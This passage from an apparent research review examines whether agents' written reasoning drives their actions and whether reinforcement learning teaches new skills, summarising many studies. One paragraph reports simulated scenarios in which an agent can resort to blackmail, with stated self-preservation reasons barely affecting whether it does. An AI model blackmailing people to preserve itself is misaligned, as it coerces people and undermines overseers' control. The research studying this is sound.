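Switching off reasoning also reduces computation, because a language model does more calculation before it acts if it writes more tokens first, whatever those tokens are. Testers usually control for this with filler text, replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots. If the dots restore the score, the content of the reasoning didn't matter. The control is imperfect because a model can write an intermediate result into its reasoning and use it later, which it can't do with dots.

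Researchers can also equalise computation by spending the saved tokens on extra attempts. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, a 2025 study of older models, counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. With similar numbers of tokens, many short attempts usually solved more problems than fewer long ones. This control suits puzzles better than agents, which often can't undo a bad attempt.

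Finally, training may make the model drift further from its starting point when it doesn't reason. The second model gained 60.7 points in Sokoban without reasoning and only 35.7 with it, so perhaps it lost more elsewhere without reasoning because it had learned more Sokoban. Liu and colleagues also ran a longer training run with reasoning, and its results count against this explanation. The gain in Sokoban was larger, at 68.4 points, yet the total elsewhere was still 64.1, compared with 42.8 for the agent without reasoning. But the gain in Sokoban is only a rough measure of drift. A better measure is how far the model's probabilities for the same prompts have moved from the starting model's, and a tester could compare copies that have moved equally far.

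### Whether the action follows the text

An agent might also choose its action first and then write a justification, which would look like reasoning but have no influence on the action. Researchers test for this by changing the reasoning instead of removing it.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which an agent has to archive the unlocked log files and leave the locked ones alone. The agent sees at the start which files are locked. Later it receives announcements that a particular lock has been switched, but not whether the file is now locked, so it has to keep track. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose a locked file in 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete something, compared with about 2 per cent with reasoning.

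They then took 400 saved situations for each model and varied the text just before the command. The table shows how often an attempt targeted a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct list of every lock and location | 32% | 16% |
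| The agent's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots made almost no difference, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. The correct list helped much less than the agent's own reasoning, and the agent often moved a file that the list marked as locked. Evidently the agent also needed to work out what the facts meant for its next command. The same problem shows up in the full runs without reasoning, where 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations involving log files concerned a file whose lock status hadn't changed since the agent last saw it.

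Reasoning also mattered when a fact had gone out of date. In one test, a file's lock had been switched once since the start. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the old value. It moved the file in 17 of 122 cases when the file was now locked, and in only 4 when it was unlocked. With reasoning, it moved the file in 4 cases when it was locked and 37 when it was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B also stopped moving most of the locked files when it reasoned, but it didn't move more of the unlocked ones.

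In the most direct test, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the history where the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it really was unlocked (45). The history made little difference when the reasoning was the same. But when the researchers edited only the reasoning's statements about the lock, the action changed in one pair. The agent seems to follow the plan in the reasoning more than the facts the plan is based on.

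The swap had much less effect on Qwen3.5-9B when the lock had been switched since the start, so even within this one task, the result doesn't hold for both models in every version.

Reasoning kept from earlier turns helped these agents much less than reasoning written in the current turn. Over eight turns, deleting the earlier reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's violation rate by only half a percentage point. Over sixteen turns, deleting it raised the rate from 1.7 to 4.6 per cent. The games in which Astra benefited from retained reasoning are longer still.

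### Cutting the reasoning short

If the text guides the action, we should be able to see when the model makes its choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in a grid world where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They stopped its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. It typically settled about halfway through the text, so in about half of the decisions the second half of the reasoning did not change the preferred move.

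Yet the text had a strong influence. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an excerpt from a different decision, the model gave that decision's move a probability of 60 to 67 per cent, and its original move only 13 to 17 per cent. Adding even one sentence in favour of the second-best move always changed the choice when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70 per cent, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

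These forced choices may exaggerate the influence of the text, because the model has no chance to correct the mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), which doesn't test agents, found that models allowed to continue often recover from corrupted steps, helped by expressions of doubt that lead them to check their work. Paraphrasing the reasoning tends to remove those expressions, and accuracy falls even though the content is the same. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore not good evidence that a model had memorised the original wording.

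A good agent may not always follow its reasoning text. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test on 400 pairs of ALFWorld actions, in which researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action. The original model followed the argument 81.75 per cent of the time and chose the right action in 2.25 per cent of cases. After training, it followed the argument 28.25 per cent of the time and chose correctly in 50.75 per cent of cases. The trained agent's actions depend less on the inserted text, but that is a poor reason to conclude that it reasons less, since it may be checking the argument against what it observes.

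After researchers delete a reasoning step, the model may write it again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by generating many continuations and measuring the effect only in those where the idea stays out of the text. In simulated scenarios where an agent can resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did. A model's stated reason may therefore have little effect on its action, even if its reasoning as a whole matters a great deal.

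These results show that written reasoning can cause an action, which is necessary but not sufficient for the argument for transferable reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi worked in a single environment, as did Okcu and colleagues. Testing transfer would require swapping the reasoning both in the environment where an agent trained and in a held-out one, then checking whether the text influences the agent's actions more in the held-out one.

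### When reasoning makes an agent worse

More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) tested four models that are now old, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added instructions to reflect on past moves and, in some versions, to plan ahead.

One game offered two slot machines, and the agent had to find the one that paid better. With reflection and planning added, Llama3-8B's median score fell from 40.35 to 34.00, and DeepSeek-R1-14B's fell from 41.00 to 32.05. Trying both machines is generally sensible, but the added reasoning led the agent to keep doing so even after one had clearly proved worse.

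On harder games, the same instructions often helped the smaller models. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the median number of disks moved to the goal rose from 0.2 to 1 for Llama3-8B but fell from 2 to 1 for Llama3.3-70B. Results also varied widely between runs. With reflection and planning, Mistral-Nemo-12B scored from 10 to 33 in three runs of rock, paper, scissors, so a tester with only one run could have reported either a large gain or a large loss. The instructions also made the prompts much longer, which may have distracted the smaller models, so we can't attribute the losses to reasoning alone.

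The Tower of Hanoi results also fit poorly with the memorisation account. The models could recite the seven moves that solve the three-disk puzzle, but as agents they didn't apply them, and made about 30 moves on average without finishing the puzzle.

*RAGEN* (2025), another study of older models, found that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. Its agents trained on a choice between two professions with different payoffs, such as teacher and engineer. On a new pair of professions, they scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 81 per cent without. When the researchers reversed the payoffs, so that familiar associations misled the agents, they scored 68 per cent with reasoning and 56 per cent without. Reasoning helped in both tests, but less in the second, which departed further from training.

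In Sokoban, reasoning made little difference to most scores, and on a version with a new vocabulary the agents did better without it, scoring 26 per cent rather than 19. But this was a weak ablation, because the agents' reasoning had shrunk from about 307 tokens to 90 during training, and the agents that were supposed not to reason still wrote about 60. *RAGEN* suggests that a reward for the final result doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error, so training does little to maintain good reasoning.

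Lin and colleagues' model did well at Sokoban after training on worked solutions from a stronger model, so the game isn't the obstacle. The agents in *RAGEN* instead had to learn from their own reasoning, and some earned high rewards for reasoning that made no sense.

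## Find out whether training taught a skill or drew out an old one

Suppose the shopping agent scores higher in the kitchen after training in the shop, and its actions in the kitchen depend on its written reasoning. That still doesn't show where it learned to reason. Training may have taught it a new skill, or only a useful habit, such as checking its work. Or perhaps the starting model could already do the kitchen tasks now and then, and training made it succeed more often.

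In the last case the agent may well be reasoning, but it learned to do so in pretraining, and the shop contributed little. Three tests can help distinguish the explanations, because each explanation predicts different results.

| Test | The ability was already there | Training added a habit | Training taught a new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the starting model many more attempts | It solves nearly all the same tasks | It solves many of them | It still fails |
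| Train with random rewards | Much of the gain may remain | Some may remain, if the model already had the habit | No gain |
| Tell the starting model to check its work | Perhaps a small gain | A large part of the gain appears | Little change |

### More attempts for the starting model

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Making exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. For each problem,

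pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts contains no correct one. If 5 of 100 attempts are correct, then

pass@1 = 1 − 95/100 = 5%

pass@10 = 1 − C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) = 42%

A benchmark's pass@*k* is an average over its problems, so it can fall while pass@1 rises. For example, a starting model might solve one of a benchmark's two problems in half its attempts and the other in 1 per cent. Its pass@1 would be about 26 per cent and its pass@256 about 96 per cent. If training made the model always solve the first problem and never the second, both figures would become 50 per cent.

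Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

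| Test | One attempt, before training | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

They also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics competition, a starting model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

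With so many attempts, a model can guess a numerical answer, so Yue and colleagues removed the AIME24 problems that the starting model could sometimes answer without reasoning. They then read its solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Leaving aside one ambiguous case, they found a valid argument for five of the six problems it had answered correctly. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

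Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models find correct solutions more often but adds no new kinds of reasoning. The evidence that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve is less consistent. After 150 training steps, the model solved 97.2 per cent of MATH500 problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), a point more than the starting model, and it fell below the starting model only later in training. Yue and colleagues did not train agents that act over many turns, and they suggest that such agents might learn something new.

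This test also needs a baseline of random play when it is used on agents. At a rate of one win in 355 attempts, random play would have a 94 per cent chance of winning the first level of ls20 at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a single win in that many attempts would not show that an agent already had an ability for training to draw out.

### New skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that a model has little reason to learn a new skill if it can already solve most of the training problems. They built a task that pretraining couldn't have covered, using 25 small text functions with meaningless names. For example, `func_16` removes repeated neighbouring letters and `func_15` puts each letter in brackets, so `func_15(func_16("aab"))` gives «a»«b».

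The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B until it could apply each function given only its name. Then they applied reinforcement learning to problems that combine two functions, rewarding only correct final answers. The test used functions that the model had learned individually but never combined in training.

The model practised only on pairs of functions, but its accuracy rose from about 5 to 30 per cent on combinations of three and from 1 to 15 per cent on combinations of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both scores close to zero. Further fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs also left them close to zero, with accuracy on combinations of three never rising above 2.6 per cent.

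On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model when given more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. On harder problems, more attempts widened the gap. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

The skill also carried over to a different kind of task, the arithmetic game Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17 per cent of problems with three numbers. It solved 35 per cent after practice at combining text functions, compared with about 20 per cent after practice on single functions, which served as a control for the effect of training in general. A model with the same practice at combining but no Countdown basics failed completely.

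The skill may not have been entirely new. In more than half of its failures, the starting model ignored the fact that there were several functions. It had just been fine-tuned on single functions only, which may have suppressed an ability the original Llama had. A tester could check by giving the original Llama the function definitions and asking it to solve the combinations.

### The dispute in 2026

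Later studies mostly ask when models learn to combine skills. Practising each skill separately usually isn't enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of mathematical skills did well on each skill but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) shows mathematically why no guarantee can hold for tasks of every length. Suppose a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 100 into a list, one by one, and always gets the 57th wrong. It scores 99 per cent on single insertions but never gets the whole list right.

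Practising combinations helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of joined mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion scored 78.4, compared with 58.5. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed all solutions built on dividing two numbers and adding a third from Countdown training, but the trained model still produced them.

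*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues'. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems improved a model only if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those, the model didn't improve, even though it knew every separate step. But Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5 per cent of the three-function problems before reinforcement learning, so it must sometimes have combined functions correctly. That gave training something to reward, which may explain the whole difference.

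Qu (2026) argues more generally, in *Primitives and Paths*, that we can't tell whether reinforcement learning taught an ability or drew out an old one until we know what the starting model can do. This means measuring whether the model ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when asked for that step alone. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could reliably do every step but didn't improve because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A little teaching on combining steps fixed this.

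For the shopping agent, a tester would measure both the separate skills and the whole task in the kitchen before any shop training. If the agent can find an apple, carry it and use a microwave, but fails all 1,000 attempts to heat an apple, a success after training is good evidence that it learned to put the steps together. If it heated the apple in 50 of those attempts, the training may only have made it succeed more often at something it could already do.

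In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the strongest recent evidence that training can teach new skills. They trained a small model from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what its pretraining contained and could check every step it wrote. Reinforcement learning first made individual steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts, which it reused on other problems. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions instead produced many invalid shortcuts.

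In a repeat of the main test, Qwen3-4B had to simplify logical circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model could reach compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables, and on one type of problem that had never required them in training. Because the starting model did occasionally produce these solutions, someone could still say that training drew them out. But an ability that appears less than once in a thousand attempts is of little use to an agent, and turning it into a dependable method is much of what people mean by learning a skill.

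### Random rewards

Giving the starting model more attempts shows what it could already do, but not what caused a gain. To investigate the cause, researchers can repeat the training with the same number of attempts and updates, but reward attempts at random. The model then can't learn from the rewards which answers are right, so any gain that remains must come from something else.

With Qwen models, a lot can remain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Only the difference clearly depends on the rewards being correct:

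29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points

Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even Qwen's gain largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

There are three competing explanations for why random rewards can improve a model's results. The first is that *clipping*, a limit on how far each update can change the model, may favour outputs that were already likely, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that a strong model's attempts are mostly sound, so rewarding them at random does little harm. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random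 rewards didn't help consistently and sometimes did harm.

The effect isn't unique to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same attempts with the same random rewards. One set of attempts raised the first version's scores by 13.7 points and the second's by 2.9. Another set raised them by 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. Because both versions learned from the same text, the difference between them must come from something in the models, not from the quality of the attempts.

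A claim about transfer in a Qwen model therefore needs the random-reward control on the same held-out test. Testing a second model family and using problems newer than the model would also help. Much of the evidence in this field, including Xi and colleagues' transfer tables, comes from Qwen models, and few studies report the control.

### From simple games to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation game. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. The training contained no mathematics. The table compares self-play with imitating a stronger model's play in 25,000 games, using average scores on eight tests, six of them mathematical.

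| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |

The gains are largest for "base" models, which have had little training in answering questions. Such models may fail for simple reasons, such as putting the answer in the wrong form. Results from Pig Dice, a game outside the training, suggest this. The 4B starting model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 0.2 per cent of games. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97.6 per cent, and so did an ordinary instruction-tuned model with no training on these games. Noughts and crosses, poker and negotiation are unlikely to have each taught the same dice skill.

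To find out what carried over to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 look for three patterns in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, working through cases one by one appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. Working through cases is common in mathematics and in the texts that models train on, so the similar figures don't show that the model learned it from games. A more useful test would compare how often the pattern appears in mathematics solutions before and after training, and do the same for a model trained on random rewards.

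*SPIRAL* includes a related control, in which the model played against an opponent that moved at random. Training collapsed and mathematics scores didn't improve, so practice in producing moves wasn't enough. But good play still beats a random opponent more often than bad play does, so this control doesn't test the effect of random rewards. Octothinker, which isn't a Qwen model, gained 8 points, and that is better evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen.

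### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics improves performance in other areas. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of a larger model's worked solutions. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

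| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.

Most of the apparent improvement in other reasoning, after both kinds of training, comes from one of those four tests, ACPBench, which tests planning. The starting model scored 10.7 per cent on it, and the trained copies scored 65.4 after reinforcement learning and 68.6 after imitation. A jump that large after either kind of training looks more like a model learning to answer in the right form than learning to plan. On the other three tests, the average gain was 9.5 points from reinforcement learning and 0.9 from imitation.

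So practising mathematics by reinforcement learning did improve performance elsewhere, including by 11 points in programming. But without a random-reward control, we can't say how much of the improvement came from the mathematics. The losses after imitation agree with Chu and colleagues' results on changed rules, and are open to the same dispute over how the researchers chose the examples.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models, using a *transferability index*:

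index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher than those trained by imitation. But the index can mislead, because a small gain in mathematics makes it very large. One copy of Qwen3-14B, trained to imitate short solutions, improved only from 27.7 to 32.3 per cent in mathematics, and its index on other reasoning was 741.5. The copy trained by reinforcement learning gained more in both areas, yet its index was 79.6.

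### Hanabi and three results of training

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players try to lay down cards in order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and has to work out what they hold from a limited number of hints. *Playing with Fire* (ICML 2026) reports on models trained and tested in three harnesses, which differ in how much of the game's state they show and how much the model has to work out. For example, one harness could list the cards a player might still be holding, while another leaves that to the model.

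A model with 4 billion parameters made large gains in the harnesses where it trained. These were *local gains*, since they didn't carry over to a held-out harness that required basic knowledge of the game. More training in one harness could even lower the model's score in another harness where it had trained.

A 120-billion-parameter model, which already played Hanabi better than the small one, improved in every held-out harness after similar training. *Playing with Fire* concludes that transfer depends on competence before training. This agrees with Qu's argument, but comparing two models can't establish it, because the larger one differs in more than its knowledge of Hanabi. A cleaner test would be to teach the small model the basics of the game, repeat the training, and check whether its gains carry over to the held-out harnesses.

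The third result is *easier later training*. The researchers made 10,000 puzzles, called FIREWORKS, in which the model has to work out what the players know about their hidden cards. The small model could solve almost none of them in one attempt. They trained it on these puzzles and then on Hanabi, and tested it on hard logic problems unrelated to the game.

| Stage | Hard logic problems solved within eight attempts |
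|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.15 |
| After FIREWORKS | 0.37 |
| After further Hanabi training | 0.61 |

The gain is large, but each figure allows eight attempts at each problem. If all the problems were equally hard, the success rate for a single attempt would have risen from about 2 per cent to 6 and then 11 per cent. The model also wrote longer answers after FIREWORKS training, so part of the gain may come from a habit of working for longer. A tester could give the starting model the same number of tokens, spread over more attempts, and see how far it catches up.

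FIREWORKS also made the next stage of training faster. When the researchers rewarded the model for tracking hidden cards and judging moves at the same time, the two goals interfered with each other and learning was slow. A model already trained on FIREWORKS reached the same reward in roughly half the steps. But its skill at tracking cards didn't carry over directly to a new harness.

An agent trained in the shop might score no better in the kitchen at first but learn the kitchen twice as fast. An ordinary transfer table doesn't show this benefit, because it records scores immediately after the shop training. To measure it, the tester would train both the starting model and the shop-trained copy in the kitchen and compare how quickly they improve. A faster start wouldn't necessarily mean the agent had learned a new skill, though, because reinforcement learning can build on even a few early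 successes.

### Habits learned at a computer

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (January 2026) reported a case where the habit explanation looks plausible. They gave models a simple virtual computer for running commands and editing files. They trained the models on general reading tasks, storing the documents as files so that the models had to look for the information. They rewarded only the final answer.

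They then tested the models on text questions without the computer. Qwen3-4B's mathematics score had risen from 46.0 to 51.0 per cent. Training on the same tasks without a computer raised it to only 48.5, so the extra 2.5 points seem to come from using the computer during training. Averaged over all six subjects, the model trained with a computer gained only 1.5 points, but the copy trained without one lost slightly.

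Where the documents were stored during training also affected the score. The model that trained at the computer but received the documents in its prompt scored 47.7 per cent in text-only mathematics, compared with 51.0 for the model that had to search for them in files.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits that the model carried over from working on the computer, where every action gets a visible result. In the smaller model's text answers, phrases such as "let's verify" rose from 20.2 to 36.9 per answer, while its use of headings, lists and similar structure barely changed. In the larger Qwen3-Coder-30B, checking phrases rose only from 0.77 to 0.88 per answer, while structure increased by more than half. Its mathematics score still rose by 3.8 points, so more frequent checking can't be the main reason for that model's gain. Averaged over the six subjects, it also gained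 about as much from training without a computer as from training with one.

Even for the smaller model, counting phrases doesn't show that the checks did anything, because a model can write "let's verify" and then repeat the same mistake. The tester should count how often a check turns a wrong answer into a right one, before and after training, and also ask the starting model to check its work. If that instruction alone brings the mathematics score close to 51 per cent, training with the computer taught the model when to use an ability it already had.

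## Trace the ability to training data and to the model's internals

Suppose the shop-trained agent heats an apple for the first time. It may have followed a procedure it stored in training, or assembled one on the spot from smaller skills, such as searching a room and using appliances. Its behaviour may not show which, but someone with the training data and the model's weights can look there for evidence. A stored procedure should trace back to training examples that show the whole procedure. A procedure assembled on the spot should trace back to examples of its parts, and should use internal components that also serve other tasks.

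Few testers have access to a model's training data and internals, so most of the evidence comes from small or older models. Most of it also comes from models answering questions, not from agents acting over many turns.

### Writing all of the training data

Creating the training data is the surest way to know what a model has learned from. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems.

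Each problem starts as a set of linked quantities. For example, a valley might have two elephants and three more lions than elephants, and the task is to find the total. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. The generator then writes the problem as a story about a zoo, a city's schools or a film festival, so the same arithmetic can appear in different contexts. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the answer are right.

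Zhang and colleagues pretrained models mostly on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, and varied how many school problems they added. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems and tested whether the models could solve school problems within 128 attempts.

| School problems in pretraining | Share of school problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
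|---|---|---|
| None or 0.1%, with two operations | 50% | Reinforcement learning fails |
| 1%, with two operations | 50% | Success even with 20 operations |
| 1%, with two operations | 0% or 1% | Very little transfer |
| 1%, with two operations | 10% | A gain of more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

The paper's main result is that about 1 per cent exposure in pretraining is enough for reinforcement learning to build on. But half of the reinforcement learning problems in that experiment were about schools, so the school context wasn't held out. When it was held out, 1 per cent exposure to simple school problems was not enough, but 0.1 per cent was enough if the problems covered the full range of difficulty. The content of the examples therefore matters as well as their number.

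These percentages are hard to apply to large models. One per cent is a far larger share of the pretraining data than any one household simulator is likely to have in an internet-sized collection. Every model in the experiments trained on 10 billion tokens, so one per cent was always about 100 million tokens, and the results can't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. But a large model may need fewer examples because it already knows the vocabulary of almost any environment, whereas a small model pretrained without school problems had presumably never encountered words such as "highschool".

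Zhang and colleagues also compared the structure of correct school solutions with that of zoo problems. With up to ten operations, the models mostly reproduced familiar structures. On harder problems they produced more new structures, so they can't have been copying whole solutions. They could still have stored a method for working through any such problem one quantity at a time, because the worked solutions in pretraining all demonstrate it.

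### Tracing an answer to documents

For a model that someone else has trained, researchers can ask how its answer would change if a particular document had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too long. *Influence functions* estimate the result from the finished model:

influence of *x* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and *L* is the model's prediction error on document *x*. The gradient ∇*f* gives the change in weights that would raise the answer's probability fastest, and −∇*L* gives the change that training on the document would produce. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction, and so how far the document can move the weights. A document scores high if it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer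 more likely. A score of 1 means that the document multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7.

The best-known use of this method on reasoning is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A factual question might ask for the tallest mountain in the world. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations.

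The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the reasoning questions, the researchers found answers in those documents only twice for the smaller model, each time spread over separate documents, and never for the larger. Lower-ranked documents in the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

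For reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included one that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, this pattern mostly disappeared. They concluded that the models learn procedures from documents and apply them to new numbers.

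This is good evidence against stored answers, but it doesn't favour transferable reasoning over stored procedures. A model that learned the slope formula from a textbook and applies it to new points is using a stored procedure. Documents that helped with slopes usually didn't help with other kinds of reasoning question, so the study found no general method that worked for all of them.

The sample was also only a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on rare documents outside it, but they consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. Their estimates cover only the network's *feed-forward layers*, which process each position in the text separately. They treat *attention*, which moves information between positions, as fixed.

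*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) also looks for influence between subjects, but in fine-tuning data. It reports that mathematics examples can improve programming reasoning and vice versa, with hard mathematics problems and easy programming problems helping most. This result is closer to transfer, although the estimates again leave out attention.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

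An influence score is only a prediction about retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in *Under the Influence*. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that should teach a particular fact or point of grammar, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences.

Removing the sentences that state a fact from the training data does not always stop a model from answering correctly. A model trained on Wikipedia gave correct answers for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported well enough to test. The researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each of these 660 facts, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. The retrained model failed on 261 of the facts but still answered about 400 correctly. It may have inferred some of these answers from related facts, or favoured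 answers that are common in general.

For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, at most 26 per cent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. With K-FAC, a close relative of the method that Ruis and colleagues used, 66 per cent mentioned only one part. So even when a model has learned a fact from particular sentences, most of the top-ranked sentences may be others. This makes the missing answers in Ruis and colleagues' reasoning rankings weaker evidence, although they searched 500 documents per question, not ten.

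For grammar, up to 86 per cent of the top-ranked sentences were relevant for one construction, but only 30 per cent were for sentences such as "The boy hurt himself". A standard keyword search found relevant sentences every time for the latter, so a tester should run one for comparison before relying on influence scores. Some of the other high-ranking sentences could have helped indirectly. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links "boy" with a masculine pronoun.

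Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test reasoning, and their models are much smaller than Cohere's. Ruis and colleagues also ran a retraining check, but on fine-tuning data. Removing the documents they estimated to be most influential lowered accuracy on reasoning and reading tasks more than removing the same number at random. Their estimates are therefore better than chance at identifying the data a model learns from, but nobody has confirmed the pretraining result by retraining a model as large as Cohere's.

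### Steering the starting model

Researchers with access to the weights can also study what training changed inside the model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make a base model perform like its trained version without changing the base model's weights.

They first sorted sentences from the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, according to the internal activity that accompanied them. The categories correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each category, they found a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that can be added to the starting model's internal activity to push it towards that kind of step. The combined system, which they call a hybrid, writes a solution as follows.

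1. The starting model and the trained model each predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the trained model's internal activity determines which category of step comes next.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the starting model's activity, and the starting model then chooses the token.

The measure of success is how much of the difference in accuracy this closes:

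gap closed = (hybrid − starting model) / (trained model − starting model)

The table shows results on MATH500, the set of mathematics problems that Yue and colleagues also used.

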